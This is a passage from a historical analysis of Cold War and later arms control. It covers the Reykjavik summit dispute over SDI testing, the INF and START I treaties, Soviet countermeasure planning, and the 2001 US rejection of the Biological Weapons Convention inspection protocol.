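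Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share missile defense technology seriously. The United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, he said, and sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the Strategic Defense Initiative if he thought its benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

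Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share the system. Blanton and Savranskaya believe Reagan was sincere, but they report that no one in his cabinet thought the United States could or would share it. McFarlane later wrote that military and intelligence officials would never have accepted open laboratories. Their reluctance would have been reasonable, because sharing a defense reveals much about its weaknesses. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, long before there was anything to share, so his successors would have to keep the promise.

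### The final session

The last meeting began at 3:25 p.m. on October 12, broke for an hour, and ended at 6:50. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for this session and the Soviet *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), which covers the part after the break, agree on the main points but differ in small ways. For example, Gorbachev tells Reagan that he is three steps from becoming a great president in the American version and two steps in the Soviet one.

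Before the break, Gorbachev read out a proposal that adopted the American schedule of two five-year periods. Reagan returned with a final text that used much of the Soviet wording.

| | Soviet proposal | Final US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years; strict observance | The same |
| Research and testing | No testing of space components in space; research and testing in laboratories allowed | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
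| First five years | Cut strategic offensive arms by 50 percent | The same |
| Second five years | Eliminate the remaining strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a mutually acceptable solution | Either side may deploy defenses unless both agree otherwise |

Gorbachev immediately asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratories" on purpose. Reagan said they had. Gorbachev then asked why the US text covered all strategic weapons in the first period but only ballistic missiles in the second, which would leave out bombers. Reagan explained that he had heard during the break that the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles. After some confusion, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied, "We can do that." Shultz said, "Let's do it."

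The two leaders then returned to whether SDI testing should be confined to laboratories. Reagan argued that researchers eventually have to test outdoors what they have developed indoors. He said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that if he let the Americans test in space while both countries destroyed their missiles, people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle.

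Reagan could not see why anyone would fear a defense against weapons that no longer existed. His reasoning makes sense for the end of the ten years, but Gorbachev was worried about the years before that, when the same defense would matter more as the number of missiles fell. Suppose a defense can stop 400 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the other side's force. A country with 10,000 warheads would have 2,000 left, and 1,600 would get past the defense. A country that had cut its force to 500 would have 100 left, and the defense could stop them all.

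The written Soviet proposal was narrower than Gorbachev's spoken demands. It would have banned testing space components in space, which might have allowed tests at ranges on the ground. In the Soviet transcript, however, he also objected to tests in the atmosphere, and in both records he insisted on confining the work to laboratories. In his last statement, he said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Reagan had just asked him to suggest a different word for "laboratory", but neither man explored whether a ban limited to space would be enough.

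### How far the technology was from working

Six months later, the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, released *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a detailed study of the beam weapons on which many hopes for SDI rested. Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues from universities, companies and military and national laboratories found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense, and that some lasers needed far more.

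| Laser | Demonstrated | Needed for missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more |
| Excimer | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times more |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of one micrometer | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Peak power of 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts |

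Besides more power, a laser weapon needed optics that could hold its beam on a small part of a moving missile thousands of kilometers away. The designs required large mirrors with 10,000 to 100,000 actuators, small motors that correct the beam, when only several hundred were commercially available. Bloembergen and colleagues doubted that expensive equipment in orbit would survive an attack. They also thought that an attacker might find it easier and cheaper to use decoys, strike the laser platforms, or take other countermeasures than the defender would find it to build the system. On this evidence, the weapons were far from meeting any of Nitze's criteria.

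Their central estimate was that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be needed for an informed decision on whether directed-energy weapons could work and survive. That would have taken the United States to 1997 at the earliest, even with no new treaty limits. The Soviet proposal would have restricted testing until 1996. Reagan and Gorbachev gave up a possible agreement because they disagreed about how research could be done during a period in which, by this estimate, the United States would not have learned whether its most ambitious weapons were worth building.

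The study was disputed, and it covered only part of the program. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory published a more optimistic paper in May 1987. He also challenged the study on ten technical issues in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*, where the study's two chairmen answered each point. The study did not evaluate kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. The American Physical Society's *Reviewers and authors comment on report* notes that SDI's managers had moved their short-term emphasis to these weapons while the study was under way. Kinetic weapons needed no breakthrough in laser power, and a ban on outdoor tests would probably have hindered them more than it would have hindered directed energy weapons.

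The program's later history supports those who doubted that the shield Reagan had described would work. The United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without getting an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources*. Advisers in both governments had expected something like this, though nobody at Reykjavik could have known it.

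### Would the laboratory limit have stopped the research?

Yonas thinks Reagan would have given up little by accepting the limit. There were enough unsolved problems to keep SDI's scientists busy for ten years, and "plenty of wiggle room" in what counted as a laboratory. Gorbachev offered at the final session to let the laboratory work include mockups and prototypes. American hard-liners warned that Congress would not pay for such a constrained program. Yonas disagrees because, in his experience, Congress tended to increase laboratory funding when nuclear testing was limited, as a hedge against cheating.

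Shultz told reporters in Reykjavik that the limit would keep the program from proceeding "at all forcefully". He had a point about some of the work. The American physicists had described experiments on a mountain in Hawaii that corrected low-power laser beams for atmospheric distortion, and engineers would have had to repeat these at much higher power, which is difficult to do indoors. But most of the largest gaps were in the lasers themselves, where scientists could make a great deal of progress indoors. The limit would probably have slowed kinetic weapons and full-system tests while leaving much of the directed-energy research intact.

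Gorbachev's argument was not entirely consistent. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the morning of October 12 records him assuring Reagan that the limit would pose no political, practical or technical obstacle to SDI. That afternoon he called off the agreement over the same limit. He may have meant that the Americans could learn as much as they liked if they did not turn the knowledge into weapons. That distinction did little to reassure Reagan, who had promised a defense and not just research.

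### Could either government have carried out abolition?

Nikolai Sokov, an arms control specialist, thinks the laboratory dispute has received too much of the blame. He argues in *Reykjavik Summit* that the disagreement over bombers would have prevented a deal even if the leaders had settled on missile defense. The United States had far more bombers and could fly them from bases near Soviet territory, so the Soviet military could not accept a plan that eliminated ballistic missiles but kept bombers.

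The records only partly support Sokov's claim that Reagan and Gorbachev paid little attention to the difference. Gorbachev raised it repeatedly in the last session, and Reagan offered to eliminate everything. But this concession took only a few minutes and never appeared in an American text. The next day, in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan described the US offer as the elimination of all ballistic missiles. The bomber problem could easily have returned once officials began drafting a treaty.

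Sokov's objection to the timetable is stronger. The later START I treaty took seven years to bring each side down to 6,000 warheads, a cut of less than half from 1991 levels. Eliminating everything by 1996 would have been much harder, and he thinks the two countries would have had to abandon the schedule and resume arguing about missile defense.

Few people in either government had planned for abolition to succeed. In January 1986, Gorbachev had publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) reports that the Soviet officers and diplomats who drafted the plan put the chance that the United States would accept it close to zero. In Washington, Perle called a world without nuclear weapons "a total delusion". Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and Kenneth Adelman, the head of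 the arms control agency, saw the Soviet plan as an attempt to stop SDI. US allies did not welcome the idea either. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, felt "as if there had been an earthquake beneath my feet" after the summit.

SDI was the immediate cause of the breakdown at Reykjavik, but abolition by 1996 would probably have failed even without it. The effect of the dispute is better judged by the smaller agreement it blocked. Both sides had accepted a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons, and their negotiators had worked out many of the details. They had also agreed on sharp limits on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev insisted on a single package that also limited missile defense, so the leaders left without a deal on any of these weapons.

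### Which blocking effects the records support

The best-supported explanation for Gorbachev's refusal is that he feared having his missiles capped while the United States finished its defense. He raised this concern throughout the summit, and told Reagan that he could not return to Moscow having agreed to reductions while the United States prepared a space defense for the end of the decade. Soviet scientists had told him that SDI probably would not work and would be cheap to counter. In March 1986 he had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it was "time to stop being scared" of SDI. His refusal despite this advice fits the Builder and Rival example, in which a 20 percent chance of a working shield was enough for Rival to refuse.

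It is less clear how much Gorbachev feared the weapons themselves. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev believed the Americans had already developed successful SDI technology, and Soviet military advisers had given him exaggerated reports of American progress. Yet on October 11 Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical", meaning something other than a Soviet shield. He may have been bluffing. Yonas suspects that Gorbachev was more worried about the Soviet weapons industry, which was preparing to launch a prototype for a space-based laser and wanted money for more. A laboratory limit would have restrained that industry too. This theory is speculative, and Yonas himself reports that Gorbachev first forbade the launch and then allowed it.

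The evidence that Reagan overvalued going without a deal is more mixed. He did overestimate the technology, saying on October 11 that progress was so good that the United States might not need ten years. In the final session, however, he said that the country might never build SDI because of the cost. Unlike Builder, which had to choose between a shield and mutual restraint, Reagan wanted both. He valued the shield as insurance against cheating or a future "madman", and someone who wants insurance may still want it even if it is unlikely to work. Better technical advice might therefore not have changed his answer.

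Reagan's optimism may have mattered more in how he valued the trade. Shultz had advised him to trade away capabilities the United States did not have, giving the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and letting them think they were getting the overcoat. Gorbachev explicitly tied large cuts to limits on the defense, which was strong evidence that the program gave Reagan bargaining leverage. Reagan used some of that leverage when he agreed to delay deployment for ten years. He refused further limits, although the physicists later estimated that the most ambitious part of the program would not have been ready to deploy in that time.

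Both leaders cited domestic opposition, though in a different form from the Senate minority in the first section. Reagan had publicly pledged to keep SDI, and his supporters could hold him to it. Gorbachev faced unhappy generals, and he later told the Politburo that they were "hissing among themselves" about his concessions. Negotiators often exaggerate such pressures to get better terms, and Gorbachev's turned out to leave him some flexibility. On October 30, less than three weeks after the summit, he told the Politburo that he would accept SDI tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, but not in space.

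This was much closer to what Reagan had asked for. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took this position to Vienna on November 5, but by then critics in Washington and allied governments had attacked the Reykjavik proposals. The Americans declined to discuss the new position and withdrew their offer to eliminate ballistic missiles.

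## The 1987 and 1991 treaties: agreements reached while the defense program continued

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev made every arms cut depend on limits to SDI. Fourteen months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based medium-range missiles. In July 1991 he signed START I, the first treaty to reduce the two countries' strategic arsenals. Neither treaty limited missile defense, and the American program was still running when he signed each one.

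### Separating medium-range missiles from SDI

In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Soviet leaders that the talks could not progress while each issue depended on all the others. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev then wrote a memo urging him to "untie the package" of linked issues. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev thought that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also thought the initiative would offset the bad publicity from the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing, which began the day after the memo. He did not base his case on SDI or Soviet security.

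The Politburo agreed on February 26. In a record published by the National Security Archive, Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet head of state, suggested taking the SS-20, the main Soviet medium-range missile, out of the package. He called this a step backwards that might bring a partial agreement. Two days later, Soviet diplomats in Geneva handed over the offer, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) reproduces. Strategic cuts would still depend on keeping weapons out of space.

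Gorbachev had therefore made an exception for the missiles that SDI affected least. The SS-20s threatened Europe and Asia, so giving them up did not shrink the force that an American shield was meant to stop. In return, the United States would remove Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that the Soviet leadership had come to see its deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe as a mistake.

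The INF Treaty, signed on December 8, 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting intrusive inspections. At the Washington summit, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev offered on-site inspections to count the bombs on each side's strategic bombers, and Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." As Coe and Vaynman would expect, the Americans were less enthusiastic about inspections of their own forces.

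### The Soviet plan for countermeasures

At a forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly for ending the linkage. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Gorbachev had released him from internal exile two months earlier. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", expensive and ineffective against a well-armed opponent. He said the two countries should agree on deep missile cuts first and look for a compromise on SDI later. Given the timing, Sakharov may have influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much because Yakovlev relied on other arguments.

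Government scientists had reached similar technical conclusions in private. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defense industry still lobbied for a Soviet equivalent. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programs, D-20 for ground-based defenses and SK-1000 for space systems, so that it would have the technology by 1995 if it decided to build a shield.

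Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defense. The government approved the resulting plans in the summer of 1987. One program, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help missiles get through. Engineers proposed heat-absorbing coatings, engines that burned out sooner, and missiles that rotated so a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also studied giving a large missile eight separate second stages, so weapons attacking it during boost would face many targets instead of one. Another program, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack SDI's satellites.

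Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison is misleading because the industry had put nearly every Soviet space project into SK-1000, including the Mir space station. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost estimates are very unreliable. But with a twenty-to-one difference, the estimates could be well off and attacking a shield's satellites would still cost less than researching ground-based defenses.

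Countermeasures can make an agreement possible even if the defense is not limited. In the Builder and Rival example, Rival caps its missiles only if it thinks the chance q that the defense works is 17 percent or less. Suppose countermeasures cut Rival's loss from a working defense from 200 to 20 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. Signing is then worth 60 − 80q and refusing is worth 20 − 20q, so Rival signs if q is no more than about 67 percent. A January 1987 memo in Kataev's papers examined a similar danger, that the United States would withdraw from all the treaties after both countries had halved their forces.

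Podvig concludes that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue reductions. That confidence explains the later concession on strategic weapons better than the one on medium-range missiles, which came about five months before the government approved the plans. Planners had intended the Protivodeystviye measures for use if the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union never put them into service.

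The evidence for economic pressure is also stronger for 1989 than for 1987. Gorbachev was already worried about the cost of an arms race before Reykjavik. Podvig agrees that military spending was a heavy burden but finds no evidence that the response to SDI added much to it, because the most expensive projects began before SDI and many of the others never got past the planning stage. Moving military resources to civilian use became prominent in the internal discussions only in about 1988.

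The negotiations also weakened the Soviet Union's own defense programs. In February 1987 officials removed the weapon-related experiments from Skif-DM, the prototype for a laser spacecraft, because testing them in orbit would have undercut the Soviet position on SDI. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error, and by September work on its successor had stopped. The missile defense around Moscow also lost some of its purpose, because it was designed to intercept up to 35 Pershing IIs, which the INF Treaty eliminated.

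### What Congress did to SDI

The Reagan administration still claimed the right to use the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty, which would have let it test SDI weapons in space. Sam Nunn, the conservative Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the treaty's ratification debate, later practice and the secret negotiating record. In March 1987 he announced that the administration was wrong about all three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

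That September the Senate voted 58 to 38 to ban spending on expanded tests that violated the traditional, narrow interpretation, according to the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*. Reagan objected, arguing in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) that the broad interpretation would save time and money. But in December he signed a compromise that kept the coming year's tests within the narrow interpretation.

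Congress had given Moscow part of what Gorbachev wanted at Reykjavik, though only for a year at a time. Putting the same limits in a treaty would have been much harder. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, told Akhromeyev that December that Congress would never ratify a strategic treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI. Carlucci had an obvious interest in saying this, but 34 senators could indeed block a treaty, whereas restricting tests through the defense budget took only a simple majority.

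Funding also limited the program. By 1989 Congress had consistently cut the administration's requests for SDI, and the goal had shrunk from a leakproof national shield to a limited defense against accidental launches, which was not due until the next century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its START documents, Nunn and the Republican senator John Warner warned President George H. W. Bush in February 1990 that Congress would not sustain funding for SDI and several new nuclear weapons without a major arms control breakthrough. SDI's funding now seemed to depend on arms control, which the program's supporters had often seen as a threat.

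Some senators wanted to restrict SDI further. McLaughlin (1990), in *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal*, complained that an amendment from two Democrats would prevent tests of the systems closest to deployment. In January 1991 Bush formally redirected SDI toward protection against limited strikes.

### Strategic cuts without an agreement on defense

At the 1987 Washington summit, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to work out a promise to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" and not to withdraw for a specified period. They did not agree on what the treaty allowed or how long the period would be. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, dismisses the wording as a "lip-stick compromise". Moscow wanted ten years followed by negotiations, while Washington offered at most seven, after which either side would be free to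 leave the treaty.

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue at that summit. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, says the issue kept blocking START until September 1989. His account fits the public record better, because Moscow still described the ABM Treaty as having "key significance" for further disarmament in the FAS's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988).

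In February 1986, eight months before Reykjavik, Nazarkin had suggested that the Soviet Union stop demanding a binding promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and instead announce that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took notes but did not respond. In September 1989 he made essentially this offer to Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. Another Soviet official said that Moscow could accept some testing of devices in space.

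*A Potential Soviet Compromise on Ballistic Missile Defense* (Nguyen, 1989) noted that some Americans discounted the concession because Moscow kept the right to leave START over ABM Treaty violations. But a threat to leave later is much weaker than a refusal to sign, especially for a country that would by then have destroyed many of its missiles. Washington also nearly created an obstacle of its own. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* (1990), Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, warned Baker that asking Moscow to agree explicitly to weapons tests in orbit would amount to "reverse linkage".

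Baker also invited Soviet scientists to visit two SDI laboratories, without asking for a visit in return. They went in December 1989. At Los Alamos, the head of a particle-beam project welcomed one visitor, V. Teplyakov, especially warmly, because the project was based on a discovery Teplyakov had published years before. Nazarkin, who accompanied the group, says that the scientists were fascinated but that the trip had no effect on Soviet policy.

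Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on July 31, 1991. The PNND's *START I Treaty* summary gives its main limits, which each side had to reach in three phases over seven years:

| Item | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Strategic missiles and bombers | 1,600 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 |

The Soviet Union also agreed to halve its force of heavy ICBMs to 154. The treaty counted a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles as a single warhead, so there were fewer "accountable" warheads than real ones. According to a BBC report reprinted by Macau Daily Times, the actual reduction was about 35 percent, leaving the United States with 9,000 warheads and the Soviet Union with 7,000.

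On June 13, 1991, the Soviet Union formally stated its right to leave START I over the ABM Treaty. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1996), General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited this statement as a reason to keep missile defense plans within the ABM Treaty. Russia did not leave START I when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

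### Did SDI bring Moscow to the table or delay the cuts?

Some supporters of SDI credit it with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms talks in 1985 and forcing the concessions that followed. The Soviet records are fairly strong evidence against the first claim. Podvig finds that Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically assess SDI until about 1985, after the two governments had agreed to resume talks. Moscow's main negotiating positions had barely changed since 1983. It did insist on discussing space weapons, because it believed offensive cuts were impossible without limits on defenses.

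The leverage claim is stronger for Reykjavik, where Gorbachev explicitly offered large cuts in return for limits on SDI. But the United States refused, and Moscow later accepted cuts without the limits. Moscow conceded on strategic weapons after it had planned countermeasures and after Congress had restricted the program, which makes it less likely that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into giving up its demand. For the INF Treaty, the American missiles in Europe are a more obvious source of leverage. When Gorbachev separated the treaty from SDI, Reagan congratulated US allies on their firmness, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987).

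The case that SDI delayed strategic cuts rests mainly on the dates. The leaders accepted a 50 percent cut at Reykjavik in October 1986 but did not sign START until almost five years later. Moscow linked the cuts to SDI for 35 of those months, and the two sides needed another 22 after it dropped the linkage. They still had to settle disputes over mobile missiles, cruise missiles and verification, and Bush had paused the talks for about half a year to review American policy. SDI might therefore have delayed START by up to three years, but probably by less, because negotiators made progress on other issues during the deadlock. Moscow shares responsibility for the delay, since it could have taken Nazarkin's advice in 1986.

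Neither side can show what would have happened without SDI. Supporters would need evidence that SDI led Soviet leaders to accept a cut they would otherwise have refused. Podvig found no such evidence in the papers of a defense-industry adviser, though those papers cannot fully show what Gorbachev was thinking. Critics would need to show that the two governments would have resolved their other disputes sooner without SDI. SDI probably delayed the strategic cuts, but there is much less evidence that it helped as leverage.

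SDI also encouraged the Soviet Union to develop new weapons, which is why Podvig (2013) argues that it had the opposite of its intended effect on Soviet investment in missiles. One project, Albatros, included a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defenses. Soviet engineers flew it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, long after SDI had ended.

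## The 2001 rejection of inspections for biological weapons

On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have let international inspectors visit laboratories and factories capable of making biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had already banned the weapons. One American objection was that inspections could expose research on defenses against a germ attack. Such research is harder to recognize as defensive than a missile interceptor is, because a laboratory testing an anthrax vaccine may use the same microbes and equipment as one preparing anthrax as a weapon.

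### A ban that depends on purpose

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession. President Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention required every country that joined to do the same. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

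The exception for protective work is hard to avoid, because researchers cannot develop a vaccine or a detector without handling the germ it targets. But the convention does not define defensive research, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on why a government does it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated it, told Congress in July 2001 that the negotiators had thought verification impossible. One reason, the State Department's Edward Lacey said at the same hearing, is that a useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one takes only pounds and the equipment fits inside an ordinary building (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). A country that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN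 Security Council, but complaining to the Council has not proved workable.

The Soviet Union took advantage of this. Its secret program became the largest in the world and eventually employed more than 60,000 people, according to *Statement by Elisa D. Harris* (2001). Iraq admitted in 1995, after a senior official defected, to producing some 30,000 liters of concentrated agent. From 1987, members were supposed to exchange information about relevant laboratories each year, but by 1995 only 70 of the 139 had submitted any, and only 11 had taken part every year.

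### What the draft protocol would have required

Talks on a legally binding addition to the convention, known as the protocol, began in Geneva in 1995. In spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a 218-page compromise to replace a 343-page text full of disputed passages. It had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Each country would report every year on biodefense work, high-containment laboratories, work with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants. Many facilities were exempt.
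- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and might visit others to clear up questions about a declaration. The host would control what they saw, and they could not take samples.
- **Challenge investigations.** A country could request an investigation of any suspected facility, declared or not, or of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak. Other members would vote on the request. The accused country could use "managed access", which means answering the inspectors' questions in a way that protects unrelated secrets.

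Supporters thought random visits would make cheating harder, though they did not expect a visit to uncover a weapons program. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, explained in a briefing excerpted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) that the best place to hide an illegal program is inside a legal one. If legal sites had to accept visits, a cheater would either risk an inspector noticing something odd or move the work to a secret site and lose the cover of a commercial plant. Leonard gave the example of Iraq, where officials told UN inspectors that the country had bought so much material for growing microbes because someone had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order.

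### The American objections

Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva. The full text of his statement appears in Mahley (2001), *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*. He complained that some countries were using the talks to weaken export controls and that the Senate was unlikely to approve the resulting protocol, but he based his case mainly on three other grounds.

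The proposed inspections would have had little power to catch cheating. Supporters had modeled the draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors can list and regularly visit the limited number of plants that make the key ingredients. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant biological facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Lacey's examples included breweries and yogurt makers. Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 100 of them, and receives five random visits a year. A weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit each year, and a careful cheater would avoid the declared sites. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

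This is a good argument against relying on visits to find weapons, but MacEachin had counted it as a benefit that visits would drive cheaters away from legal sites. The United States had also accepted the more modest goal. In September 2000 Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the protocol would not solve the problem but could make "an important and useful contribution" (*Testimony of Dr. Susan Koch*).

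American negotiators were partly responsible for the draft's weakness. According to Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, they had insisted on limiting biodefense declarations and banning sampling during visits. In 2001 they also decided to oppose declarations for production plants that did not make vaccines. This makes the complaint about weakness look inconsistent, though it does not show that the weakened draft would have worked. Leonard, who wanted to keep negotiating, agreed that the draft was less intrusive than it should have been.

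**Risk to biodefense.** The United States had the largest biodefense program that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Mahley had given Congress an example two weeks earlier. One declaration would identify a biodefense laboratory, and another would show which listed germs it handled. A hostile government could combine the two to work out which germs the United States was preparing to defend against, and choose a different one.

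Mahley argued in Geneva that exemptions would let a cheater hide, while declarations broad enough to prevent this would put too many American secrets at risk. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and Washington believed no level of openness would both expose cheating and protect its secrets. But Mahley had also told Congress that the draft no longer contained some of the most obvious traps, and when a congressman asked him for other examples of the danger, he could not think of one on the spot. Pearson, Dando and Sims note in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that the United States itself had proposed detailed wording for biodefense declarations in 1998 and 1999.

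**Risk to company secrets.** A plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its layout can reveal how the owner keeps costs down. Mahley warned that a firm that used its right to conceal this information might look guilty, and that rivals could exploit this with false accusations. Cuba had already accused the United States in 1997 of attacking it with a crop pest, and members of the convention held a special meeting to deal with the charge.

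The evidence for this objection was weaker. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and Rosenberg says they concluded each time that confidential information could be protected. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable".

More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. According to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, only the United States did not support the protocol at that session. Most of the others were unwilling to continue without the United States.

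### The secret projects

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which described three American projects that the government had kept secret.

| Agency | Work | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse | Measure how well it would spread germs |
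| Pentagon | Assembled a germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment | Show how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported | Test the vaccine given to American soldiers |

The bomb and factory tests used harmless substitutes for real germs, and work on the anthrax strain was still awaiting approval.

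CIA lawyers had concluded that the bomb project was legal because its intent was defensive, and a review led by a White House lawyer agreed. A State Department official argued that the convention bans developing weapons for any reason, so even a partial bomb was a violation. The convention's wording partly supports this objection, because the exception for protective purposes is in the clause on germs and toxins, not the one on weapons. But a model that nobody meant to use in an attack was arguably not designed for hostile purposes.

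Under the same reading, the anthrax project was easier to defend, since the exception does cover germs. But a Russian official, Alexander Gorbovsky, told reporters that developing a new strain would violate the ban, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research*. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's interpretation a "gross misrepresentation". Leonard thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". The convention has no body that could settle the dispute.

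Secrecy made the projects look worse, whether or not they were legal. Some Clinton officials acknowledged that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out all three projects. A European official quoted in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) feared that other governments would now find it easier to pass off their own work as defensive. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (Harvard Sussex Program, 2001) argued that routinely declaring the location and general nature of such work would have built confidence, while leaks of the same facts could weaken the ban.

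### How much biodefense mattered

Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was "a significant reason" for rejecting the protocol. The draft would probably have let inspectors into the Ohio laboratory that the Pentagon had chosen to make the modified anthrax. When asked whether secrecy had influenced the decision, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke answered, "Absolutely not," but then said the protocol's main problem was that it would make biodefense very hard to do. She may have been distinguishing these three projects from the program as a whole, but her answer still supports the view that biodefense mattered to the decision.

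Leonard doubted that the military was the main opponent. He thought the pharmaceutical industry had almost certainly played a larger role and that the military had gone along. Rosenberg, by contrast, argued that officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and used them to hide government concerns they did not want to state. She believed the underlying motive was an ideological dislike of arms control treaties. Both favored the protocol. They were also partly guessing, because the administration classified the review in which it found 37 problems with the draft.

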